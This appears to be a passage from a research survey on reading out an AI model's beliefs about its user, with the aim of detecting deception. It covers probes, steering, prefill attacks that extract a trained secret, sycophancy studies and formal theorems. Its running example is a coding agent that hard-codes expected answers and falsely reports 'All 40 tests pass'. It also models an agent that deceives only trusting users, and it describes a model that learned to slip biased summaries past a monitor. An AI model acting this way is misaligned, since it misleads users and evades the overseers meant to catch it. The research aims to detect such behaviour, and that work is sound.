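To see whether people agreed, the researchers had models produce ten candidate descriptions of the user for each of 90 messages, then asked annotators to choose among the first, fifth and tenth. Annotators chose the top-ranked description more than 40% of the time, against 33% by chance, though the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The largest models' structured scores separated high from low annotator ratings about 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. These figures measure whether the assumptions are right about the user. A model could score badly because it accurately stated a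 wrong assumption, or score well by guessing the user's motives when asked while acting on a different assumption.

The assumptions seem to be wrong in a consistent way. For 48 messages phrased to seek reassurance indirectly, 94% of people's judgments were that the writer mainly wanted emotional support or reassurance, but only 58% expected such support when they imagined sending the same message to an AI. For the forum posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models gave these messages average validation-seeking scores above 0.72. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learned what people want from one another and have not adjusted for what people want from a machine. A faithful readout of this assumption would reveal an error, which would make it more useful because the error would explain the flattery.

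Cheng and colleagues next looked for the assumptions in the activations, training 63 linear probes on two Llama models. The probes distinguished high from low scores well, averaging 0.81 to 0.85 on the larger model, where chance is 0.50. But most of the labels came from a model other than the one being probed. A probe that predicts *Gemini's* opinion of the user from *Llama's* activations is picking up features of the message from which any capable reader would draw the same conclusion. This is the problem described earlier, in which a readout learns the overseers' guess about the user, with Gemini as the overseer. Llama-70B's own labels did give the best result on its activations, 0.85, and they think this may be because those labels fit its internals best. The smaller Llama described users too poorly for its labels to be useful, even for probing its own activations.

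The steering results are stronger. Over nine settings of α, flattering validation rose steadily as the researchers strengthened assumptions such as "seeking emotional support", and fell as they strengthened "seeking information". Steering with probes trained directly on flattery also worked, but it cut a standard measure of answer quality by more than half at worst, compared with about a tenth for the assumption probes. This fits the idea that the assumptions help cause flattery, since changing a cause should do less damage than suppressing the flattery itself. The researchers expected a model to flatter less when it assumed its user was seeking objectivity, but it became more evasive instead. On trivia and the cancer questions, the effects were small and irregular.

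Cheng and colleagues caution that none of this shows that a single internal state is the assumption. The directions may track linguistic features that accompany the assumption, or some other unidentified cause. The researchers also found that making a model state its assumptions can increase the flattery in its next reply. Because asking can change the model's behavior, a developer who wants to know what the agent assumed when it wrote to the user should ask a copy of the agent afterward.

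### When the model denies what it knows

Cywiński and colleagues built a model for the harder case, in which the model hides information about its user. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 500 examples of people asking for advice on topics such as health and lifestyle. The answers all suited a woman in one version and a man in another. Other examples trained the model to deny having any information about the user's gender. They mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation so that the training would not leave an artificially obvious trace in the activations.

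The resulting models gave advice that fitted the user's gender but denied knowing it. On questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended only on the user's gender, they did about as well as an ordinary Gemma that had been told the gender. Each model had learned in training that all its users were of one gender. Nothing in the conversation indicated which, so word counts of the user's message could not have revealed it.

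A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the gender using one technique at a time. The most effective techniques needed no access to the activations. In a *prefill*, the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal the gender because the model learned to keep it secret only when writing as the assistant. With either technique, the auditor guessed correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding random noise to the activations and showing the model many examples of assistants revealing their secrets both helped little.

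The techniques that used activations helped too, but less. The *logit lens* shows which words the model would produce if it had to answer from a middle layer. The *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations into many features that people can try to label. Both improved the auditor's guesses when the model was giving ordinary advice, while the same information from an untrained Gemma did not. They worked less well when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues argue convincingly that the model can refuse without representing the secret in its activations, so the techniques could not find it in many refusals.

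The coding agent's model of its user may be least active when investigators question the agent about that user. The activations from when it was writing "All 40 tests pass" are a better place to look than those from its answers. Prefills may also work less well on other models than they did here. These models learned to keep one simple secret in one short round of training, and the researchers expect that secrets that arise over long, varied training could be more spread out and harder to extract.

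### Decoders that learn from what the model does

The dashboard study and the work on assumptions both took their labels from sources other than the behaviour of the model under study. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, instead used what they call a *revealed belief*. They continue the conversation with questions whose answers depend on the user trait in question, and infer the model's assumption from its replies. For example, if a user who mentioned the Eiffel Tower asks for the exchange rate with the dollar and the model gives it in euros, the model has assumed she is in a country that uses the euro. A developer could test the coding agent the same way by having a copy of the user ask how to change a setting. The agent will name a file and a line if it assumes the user is a programmer,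 and describe a menu if it doesn't.

The follow-up question can introduce its own bias. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. For real conversations, they found only two requests that worked, a mock Wikipedia biography and a mock obituary. Both worked only for gender and only with the smaller of their two models.

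To train the decoder, the researchers wrote instructions that reveal something about a user ("someone who fits in exercise a few times each month") and paired them with questions where that information matters ("How many calories should I be eating per day?"). They kept only the pairs where the model's answer showed it had used the information. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that left about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs. The decoder starts as a copy of the model it reads. It receives the activations from the user's question but not those from the instruction, so it can't get the information directly from the instruction.

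The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had reported their own gender and other details but had not written their messages to display a trait. With the smaller Llama, the decoder matched the participant's gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model. That is far below the dashboard's 94%, and probably closer to the accuracy possible in ordinary conversations. The decoder matched the model's *revealed belief* in 73% of cases, better than a linear probe trained on the participants' real genders. It therefore followed the model's assumption more closely than the truth, as a readout of the user model should. This comparison covers only conversations in which the mock biography and the mock obituary agreed about the user, so it leaves out those where the model had no settled view.

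Asking almost stopped working with the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama. Its answers matched the participant's gender 26% of the time when it answered freely and 6% when it chose from a list. Scores that low suggest that the model was avoiding the question rather than guessing badly. The decoder reached 47%, which is poor for a trait with two common values but shows that some information about gender could still be read from the model. Choi and colleagues suspect that asking will become less reliable as models become more capable.

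The researchers also tested for causation by adjusting the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, then checking whether the model's behaviour had changed too. The behaviour changed when they used a decoder that read every layer. When they used one that read a single middle layer, the decoder's answer switched to the other gender, but the model went on treating the user as before. The two decoders had been about equally accurate, so accuracy alone could not have shown which one had found something the model relied on. The kind that read every layer also predicted the effects of edits suggested by other researchers' circuit-tracing methods, although its training had included no such edits.

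A decoder is itself a language model, so it could use the activations to recover roughly what the user wrote and then make its own inferences about her. Its answers would then reflect the decoder's view of the user instead of the original model's. The answers match the original model's behaviour more closely than they match the facts, which is evidence against this possibility. That evidence is not conclusive, because a decoder copied from the model would tend to share its biases. One remedy is to restrict the information the decoder receives. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use one component to compress the activations into a short list of active concepts and a second to answer questions from that list alone, so a person can inspect the basis for each answer. They report that this method recovers user attributes, along with some things that models fail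 to report about themselves. *Activation Oracles* instead trains decoders on as wide a range of questions as possible, and includes a test on a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it.

Choi and colleagues admit that passing both of their tests does not identify the model's "true" representation of its user, and that there may be no such thing. The model may represent its assumption about the user only tacitly. For a trait this hardly matters, because a readout that predicts how the agent will treat the user, including after deliberate changes, gives the developer most of what they need. Failing to find anything is less reassuring, given the Alignment Research Center's counterexample of the scrambled program. Choi and colleagues' framework also allows the attribute to be whether the user knows a particular fact, although they mostly tested demographic attributes and habits.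 Reading out "she does not know what hard-coding means" would come much closer to the predicted belief than reading out her age.

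## Do models keep what a person believes apart from what they themselves take to be true?

The coding agent has a belief gap only if it can represent both that the bug is probably still there and that the user will think it is gone. A system that kept only one record of each fact would expect everyone to share its beliefs, so b would always equal q and nothing it said would count as deceptive. A probe for the user's beliefs might also pick up the model's own belief about the same fact by mistake. Probes for user traits don't face this problem, because a model that takes its user for a programmer has no second answer that the probe could confuse with the first.

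### The false-belief task

Psychologists use the *false-belief task* to find out when children start to understand that other people can be wrong. A story from BigToM, a collection of such tasks for language models, goes roughly like this. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker who didn't hear the order swaps it for almond milk, and Noor doesn't see the swap. The test question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher, and the right answer is oat milk, although the pitcher now contains almond milk. In a matching version Noor sees the swap, and the right answer is almond milk. A reader who just reported what was in the pitcher would get only the second version right.

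GPT-4 solves about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*, but a model can answer correctly without tracking what a person believes. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could pass such tasks but fail when he changed a detail to remove the false belief, such as by making the bag transparent. Other researchers later attributed many of these errors to the models' poor understanding of things like transparent bags, rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. Researchers could not tell from the answers alone which explanation was right, so they began to study the models' internals.

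### Probes for two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement about the pitcher. They labelled each statement twice, once from Noor's point of view and once from the point of view of a reader who knows the whole story.

| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor saw the swap | True for Noor and the reader | False for Noor and the reader |
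| Noor did not see it | False for Noor, true for the reader | True for Noor, false for the reader |

They then trained linear probes on the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true for the reader. Probes on most heads could not detect whether it was true for Noor, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy. This result is harder to explain away than the accuracy of the dashboard probes, because whether Noor saw the swap reverses which statement is true for her. A classifier that only added up evidence from separate words could get at most three of the four combinations of statement and whether she saw the swap right.

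To see whether the model used this information, the researchers pushed the most informative heads towards "true for Noor, false for the reader". The table shows how often two models then correctly answered questions about the character's belief. Guessing would score 0.50 on each version.

| | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
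| Mistral-7B, random push | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B, targeted push | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, targeted push | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

After the intervention, Mistral was better at telling the two versions of each story apart. DeepSeek mostly swapped one kind of error for another, since the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed. Before the intervention, Mistral did worse than chance on false beliefs even though some of its attention heads held the information it needed, so a probe can find a belief that the model fails to use.

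Others have extended these results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Bortoletto and colleagues that belief representations improve with model size and with training to follow instructions, and *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies similar probes to a model that watches videos of a simple grid world. But critics have questioned what such probes detect, since a classifier can succeed by memorising accidental clues in its training examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes checking for this by retraining the probe on shuffled labels and seeing whether it still succeeds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that probes for truth may also track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

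Zhu and colleagues also describe the reader's view as the model's own belief, which uses the term loosely. The story states that the pitcher contains almond milk, whereas the coding agent has to work out for itself whether the bug is fixed.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

A probe can show that a belief is present without showing how the model arrived at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps for a set of very simple stories called CausalToM. In one of them, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model seems to answer it in four steps:

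1. **Numbering.** The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. **Binding.** At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's mark and the cup's mark next to the mark for coffee. This ties character, object and drink together.
3. **Finding the drink's position.** The question names Carla and the cup, so copies of their marks travel to the end of the prompt, where the answer will start. The model uses them to find the place in the story with the same pair of marks, and brings back "second drink".
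4. **Fetching the word.** It uses "second drink" to look back at the story again, and brings back "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 *lookbacks*. In each one, the model has made two copies of the same mark. One stays beside the stored information, like an address, and the other moves to where the model needs the information and points back to that address. The researchers suggest that models learn this because a story comes before any question about it, and storing the facts so that they are easy to find takes less work than answering every possible question in advance.

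When the model is asked what *Bob* believes the cup contains, it answers "unknown", as instructed, because no drink carries both Bob's mark and the cup's. Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the answer to "coffee". At that sentence, the model creates another mark that records who can see whom. When it reaches the question, it uses this mark to look back and retrieve something about Carla, and it then includes what she did in Bob's beliefs. It probably retrieves Carla's own mark, but the researchers describe their evidence for this as preliminary.

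They tested the account by running a model on two stories and copying activations from the second run into the first. In the first story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the second story, Carla came first and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied the activations at the end of the prompt from a late layer of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them from somewhat earlier layers, it consistently answered "beer". This is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it, because at that stage the activations should contain only "first drink", and the first drink in the first story is beer. In a further test, they replaced the activations for a sentence saying one character could not see the other with those for a sentence saying he could, and the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

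Most of the published detail concerns Llama-3-70B, with further results for Qwen2.5-14B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The researchers used only stories that the models answered correctly. Nobody in the restaurant stories holds a false belief. Bob may not know what is in the cup, but he never wrongly thinks it holds tea. However, the researchers found that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, where characters do hold false beliefs.

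In these stories, the model keeps the information it needs to infer what Bob believes, but infers the belief only when a question requires it. This timing is a problem for reading out a predicted belief, because the coding agent might likewise have no value of b in its activations until it needs one to choose a message or an investigator asks for one.

### Belief and fact in the same place

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied direct conflicts between a person's belief and reality, which the restaurant stories leave out. A typical prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

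The researchers searched for a small part of the activations that would change the model's answer about Anna's belief when they copied it from another prompt. The part they found also changed the answer about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of the effect across three models. It stores a colour, but different activations, at the end of the question, determine whether the model treats that colour as Anna's belief or as the fact. When the researchers copied these activations from a prompt about a belief, the model switched every time from the real colour to the one Anna believed was real, and never gave the colour from the other prompt. Removing them in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. A separate set of activations had the same function for questions about reality.

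So these models keep belief and fact apart, but largely by selecting between them when they answer. This matters for where a developer puts a probe. Steele and colleagues trained one at the colour word, and it distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly, even though the part of the activations that controlled the colour there didn't select between them. They also cite four conditions that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe can be perfectly accurate and still fail the use condition. And if q and b pass through one shared location, a readout of one taken there could easily return the other.

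The experiments used short, uniform sentences and models of 7 or 14 billion parameters. The ability appeared somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and much larger models had no trouble with a related task.

### When the person is the user

In a story, the narrator settles what is true. A user's remark is more ambiguous because it shows what she believes and is also some evidence about the world. Suppose the user writes, "I think that last change fixed it," before the coding agent has reported anything, and the agent replies, "Yes, it's fixed."

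This looks like *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to side with their users. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines it as a change in the model's answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreement doesn't count if the model would have given the same answer anyway. But the definition covers two cases. The agent may still believe the bug is there but say it agrees with her, or her remark may have changed what it believes. Suppose it expects its reply to leave her 95% confident.

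| | q before her remark | q after it | b after the reply | Belief gap | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent agrees without accepting the claim | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The agent accepts the claim | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The user ends up equally wrong in both cases, and the agent had the same evidence about the bug. In the second case the gap nearly closes because the agent's estimate has moved to the user's. She has learned nothing that the agent knew. Writing q₀ for the estimate before the remark and q₁ for the estimate after it,

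b − q₀ = (b − q₁) + (q₁ − q₀).

The belief gap measures only the first term on the right, which is 0.10 here. The other 0.80 has moved into the second term. Strictly, an agent with q = 0.85 isn't lying, so the definition is correct on that point. But a developer who saw the gap shrink after training might conclude that the agent had become more honest when it had only become easier to persuade. Training that penalises the gap could even cause this, since moving q towards b lowers the penalty as much as moving b towards q.

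Some of this movement is justified. If the user had run the program on new inputs and watched it work, the agent should raise its estimate a great deal. If the user only says "I think that fixed it", Bayes' rule gives a rough limit on the increase. Suppose users say this twice as often when a bug is fixed as when it isn't. The agent should then move from 0.05 to about 0.10. To justify 0.85, users would have to say it about 108 times as often.

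Developers can detect the unjustified part by measuring q before the user gives her opinion, or in a copy of the conversation without it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dataset built this way. The researchers asked a model science questions with no context, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. Asking the model afterwards what it used to think would not work as well because, as Shkolnikov argues about similar experiments, its answer shows what it favours now, which may not be what it favoured before.

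### Does the model's own estimate move?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a user's claim often changes what models themselves take to be true. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a user who endorsed a wrong option. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If the models were just trying to please the user, they should have given the grader the right answer, but the user's claim shifted their answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

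The models also followed false claims from other sources, more often when the source seemed more reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. To test whether the same mechanism was behind both behaviors, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two small open models. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. This fits the view that sycophancy is ordinary learning from context that relies too heavily on what the user says.

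The private grader test can't rule out that a model repeats users' answers out of habit. A model that has learned to do this may do it whoever reads its answers, without changing its estimate of anything. The researchers note that they cannot directly establish what a model thinks beyond what it says.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, reports a result that points the other way. He had a simulated user respond to Qwen2.5-7B's answers to trivia questions. Telling the model it was wrong, without offering another answer, almost never corrected a mistake, but supplying an answer, right or wrong, often changed the model's response. Tran also had the model judge whether its answer was true. When the user had led it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, the probability it gave to "true" fell by 0.85 on average. This suggests that the model had adopted the user's answer without accepting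 it as true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work consistent with this, in which a model's late layers override learned facts in favor of the user's view. If so, the original estimate may survive in earlier layers, where a probe could find it. However, Tran also cites an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which two language models worked together, and one model's assertion could shift the other's internal representation of whether a statement was true.

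Other researchers have looked for agreement and acceptance directly in models' activations. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, report that Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise independently. This separates agreeing with a user who is right from giving in to one who is wrong, but it doesn't quite separate giving in from being convinced, because a model whose estimate had changed would also be classed as sycophantic.

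Baez and colleagues compared how models give in to users on facts and on opinions. A probe trained on factual cases detected sycophantic replies almost as well on opinions in Gemma-3-12B (0.91, where 0.50 is chance), but poorly in Llama-3.1-8B (0.61). Many opinions have no fact behind them, so the signal in Gemma may reflect giving in to the user more than a change in what the model takes to be true. In Llama, the two kinds of giving in look more distinct. A probe that can tell agreeing with a user from accepting the user's claim as true in one model may therefore not work in another.

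Whether a model's belief appears to change can depend on how it is measured. Tran trained a probe to tell Qwen's correct first answers from its incorrect ones, then applied it unchanged as the conversation went on. When the user simply asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions, while the model's stated confidence fell. On this model, the probe seems to track the answer the model sticks to rather than the correct one. The finding had some support from Llama-3-8B but did not hold up on new questions for four other models. Smolin and Wilder (2026) are more optimistic in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where they find that a single degree of belief, inferred from a model's outputs, usefully predicts how highly capable models respond to new prompts. Tran's models were mostly small, so both may be right, but anyone who reports that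 q has moved should show it with more than one measure.

### Three things a readout of belief might find

A readout that avoids the system's own estimate could still return the wrong fact about the user. We want b, which is what the system expects her to believe after the message, but the readout might return what the system thinks she believes now or what it expects her to say. The invented cases below show how far the three can differ when the message is "All 40 tests pass".

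| User, as the agent sees her | Believes now | Will believe after the message | Will say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer requires a review of all code | 0.60 | 0.90 | "I'll have to review this first" |
| She is wary but avoids arguments | 0.30 | 0.30 | "Great, thanks!" |

A readout of present belief would give the first user a gap of 0.55 whatever the agent was about to tell her, so no message could appear to mislead her. A readout trained on users' replies would probably rank the second user as more convinced. This mistake is easy to make with a language model because it is trained to predict what people write, and their beliefs matter only so far as they affect the writing. Investigators can distinguish present belief, b and the reply by changing one thing at a time. A new message should change b but not the present belief, and a new company rule about reviews should change the reply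 but not b.

Predicting what a person will do is a separate task from predicting what they believe. In the BigToM results that Zhu and colleagues list, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of questions about a character's false belief but only 81% of questions about what the character would do next. Claude 2 scored 75% and 36%. Both models are old, but the difference shows that a system can predict a belief and still fail to use it when predicting behaviour. A coding agent with this weakness might predict that its message would mislead the user, yet choose the message for some other reason.

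Zhu, Prakash, Steele and their colleagues studied what a character believes about events that the text has already described. None of them tried to decode, before a system sends a message, what belief the message will produce. This is harder because a model that writes one word at a time may not have settled on a message when it begins, and it may never compute the effects of messages it doesn't consider. An experimenter could make the problem easier by giving the agent two drafts to choose between. Before the agent chooses, the experimenter could decode the expected belief for each draft and compare it with what users come to believe after reading that draft. The experimenter could also alter the expected belief in the model's activations to see whether the agent picks the other draft.

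## Would a deceptive system keep an accurate model of its user?

There is reason to think that a capable deceiver would predict what each user will come to believe. A coding agent that falsely tells everyone "All 40 tests pass" will eventually tell someone who reads the code. An agent that can tell which users are more trusting can send the report only to people who will believe it. If errors in the user model cause some deceptions to fail, anything that makes the agent better at deceiving people should also make its user model more accurate.

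How much this matters depends on how much users differ. Suppose the agent gains 1 point when a user accepts its code, loses 1 point when she discovers the trick, and scores 0 when it gives a full account. After reading the test report, trusting users accept the code 90% of the time and discover the trick 10% of the time. For wary users, these figures are reversed. The table shows the agent's average score per conversation.

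| Share of users who are trusting | Sends everyone the test report | Gives everyone a full account | Tells the two kinds of user apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.76 |

Telling users apart gains the agent 0.40 points per conversation when half of them are wary, but only 0.04 when nearly all are trusting. In the second case, treating every user the same way works almost as well as using an accurate user model. But if the agent lost 5 points for being discovered, instead of 1, the advantage in the bottom row would grow from 0.04 to 0.22.

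### What a capable agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest formal support for this argument. It proves that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot pursue a wide range of goals without learning to predict its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses between at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability, P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its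 failure rate.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with probability P = 0.9 and an agent with failure rate δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.14 of the true probability at goal depth 11 and within 0.045 at depth 101. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate is within 0.043 if the agent can handle goals of depth 1,001. An agent that manages very long tasks must therefore have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it often fails.

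The proof recovers the probability by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. In the running example, suppose a user accepts the code 90% of the time after reading the test report. An investigator asks the agent to produce 20 such cases, and its first move must commit it to either at most k acceptances or more than k. The probability of more than 17 is 0.68, and the probability of more than 18 is 0.39. A competent agent will therefore choose "more than 17" when k is 17 but "at most 18" when k is 18. From this switch, the investigator can infer that the probability is about 0.9. The investigator only has to observe the agent's choices, so the method works without access to its activations.

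Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The average error of the recovered model still shrank at roughly the rate the theorem predicts as the agents became capable of deeper goals.

The theorem requires much less of some agents. If only 1% of users would check the code, the error bound for δ = 0.1 and depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability being estimated. A capable deceiver could therefore know almost nothing about its rarest users. The researchers also prove that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step. A chatbot trained to win approval for single replies may be closer to that case than a coding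 agent that works on a project for weeks.

People also fit the assumptions badly. A user who has discovered the trick will remember it, and this breaks one of the assumptions whether or not the state includes her memory. If it does, the agent cannot return to the state before she found out. If it does not, the probability that she accepts the next report has changed in the same state.

The theorem also doesn't quite cover strangers, because it concerns new goals in a familiar environment, and misleading a new person is more like coping with a new environment. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues conclude from this that such adaptation takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. A system that could reliably mislead people unlike any it had met would therefore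 need to know more than the 2025 theorem requires.

The belief gap also depends on what the agent expects, which may be wrong. The theorem recovers the real probabilities because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that instead assumes the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. With the sceptical engineer who saw through the test report, it could recover the reaction the agent confidently expected rather than her actual one. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot prove that deceivers have one.

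### Goals that depend on hidden beliefs

A system can observe whether a user accepts the code, but not what she believes about it. Richens and colleagues considered only fully observed environments and left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Later extensions suggest that what it must learn depends on whether its goals concern the hidden variables themselves or only their visible effects.

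*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe the current state imperfectly. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the two commitments by coin toss would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. With that restriction, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

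This is possible because the goals in Cifuentes's version refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. The agent in the proof can act at random after its first choice, and its only skill is knowing which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the best way to pursue such goals does not depend on the hidden probabilities, so an optimal agent need not know them. He also notes that penalising delay might make even his original result false.

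A coding agent, for example, could be rewarded when the user believes the bug is fixed or when she clicks "accept". In the idealised setting, the first reward would require the agent to know how its messages change her beliefs, but the second might not. Developers usually reward ratings, approvals and completed tasks because they have no way of measuring the user's beliefs.

An agent with goals about observable events may still have to remember a good deal about its user. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) treats prediction as a series of bets on whether some observable event will follow a given sequence of actions. It assumes only that the agent has low average *regret*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent fails to achieve.

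Suppose two users both write "Thanks, is it done?", but one of them asked earlier in the conversation to see every changed line. The agent has to bet on whether each will accept the code after reading the test report. The probability is 0.9 for the trusting user and 0.1 for the wary one. If the agent's memory does not distinguish them, it has to bet the same way on both, and it will be right half of the time on average when it could have been right 90% of the time. Its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. In general, if the agent confuses such users in a share s of its bets, and the correct probabilities lie at least γ above one half for one user and γ below it for the other, then

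average regret ≥ s × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

An agent with low regret must therefore remember the differences between users that change which bet is best. Nayebi calls this memory "belief-like" because it functions as a running estimate of the hidden facts.

However, the agent's information about what will happen next need not include a record of what the user believes. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, one user may accept the code because she is convinced that the bug is gone, and another because she has a deadline and has stopped caring. The agent doesn't need to tell them apart if its task ends when they click "accept", but it does if it has to keep the deception hidden for another month. When a customer complains, the convinced user will be surprised and may start investigating, while the other expected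 trouble. The longer a deception has to last, the more closely the agent's predictions must track what each user believes.

The agent's estimates of the user's beliefs may still be imprecise. Nayebi proves that even an agent that makes every simple bet perfectly may reveal only whether each probability is above or below one half. Similarly, if the user accepts code once she is 80% confident in it, the agent's model of her may specify only that the test report raises her confidence to at least 80%. If the agent's own estimate is 0.05, the avoidable error could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.90.

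A finer set of bets would reveal the agent's probability for an event more precisely. Nayebi has the agent choose repeatedly between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with known odds. If it chooses perfectly at ten evenly spaced odds, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. But ordinary work rarely presents an agent with choices this fine, so ordinary training does little to encourage such precise predictions.

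### Misleading people by habit

A system may also mislead people without making any prediction about their beliefs. Smith and colleagues adapt a scheme that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson's 1986 book on animal deception introduced, and distinguish three levels:

- In *passive* deception, the misleading signal is always present. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever it does.
- In *conditioned* deception, a cue triggers the misleading behaviour. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and one group of researchers trained a language model to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. Neither needs any idea of what the other party thinks.
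- In *tactical* deception, an agent acts because of the effect it will have on another's mental state. Researchers have reported sophisticated social deception in primates and ravens.

The dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be at either of the last two levels. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, the whining is probably conditioned.

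A developer could test the coding agent in the same way by having the user mention that she reads every change. If the agent still copies in the expected answers and reports that the tests pass, it is probably following a habit. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned a second habit of being candid with anyone who mentions reading code. The developer would need signs of scrutiny that the agent is unlikely to have seen in training, such as the user saying that she is printing out the changes to read on the train.

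Smith and colleagues discuss a language model for which this question is hard to settle. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the final decision. They deliberately biased the data so that the model was rewarded more for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which passed the monitor and still influenced the decision. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say confirming this would take further investigation.

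In such cases the knowledge about people comes from training, which tries many messages on evaluators and strengthens whatever produces the ones that work. The resulting agent can be very good at misleading people without predicting what any of them will believe. Smith and colleagues think this lower-level explanation is probably right when models trained by reinforcement learning modify tests to pass them, a case close to the running example. If the explanation is right, such an agent fails the intention condition, because no predicted belief influenced its choice of message, and the definition would not count it as deceptive.

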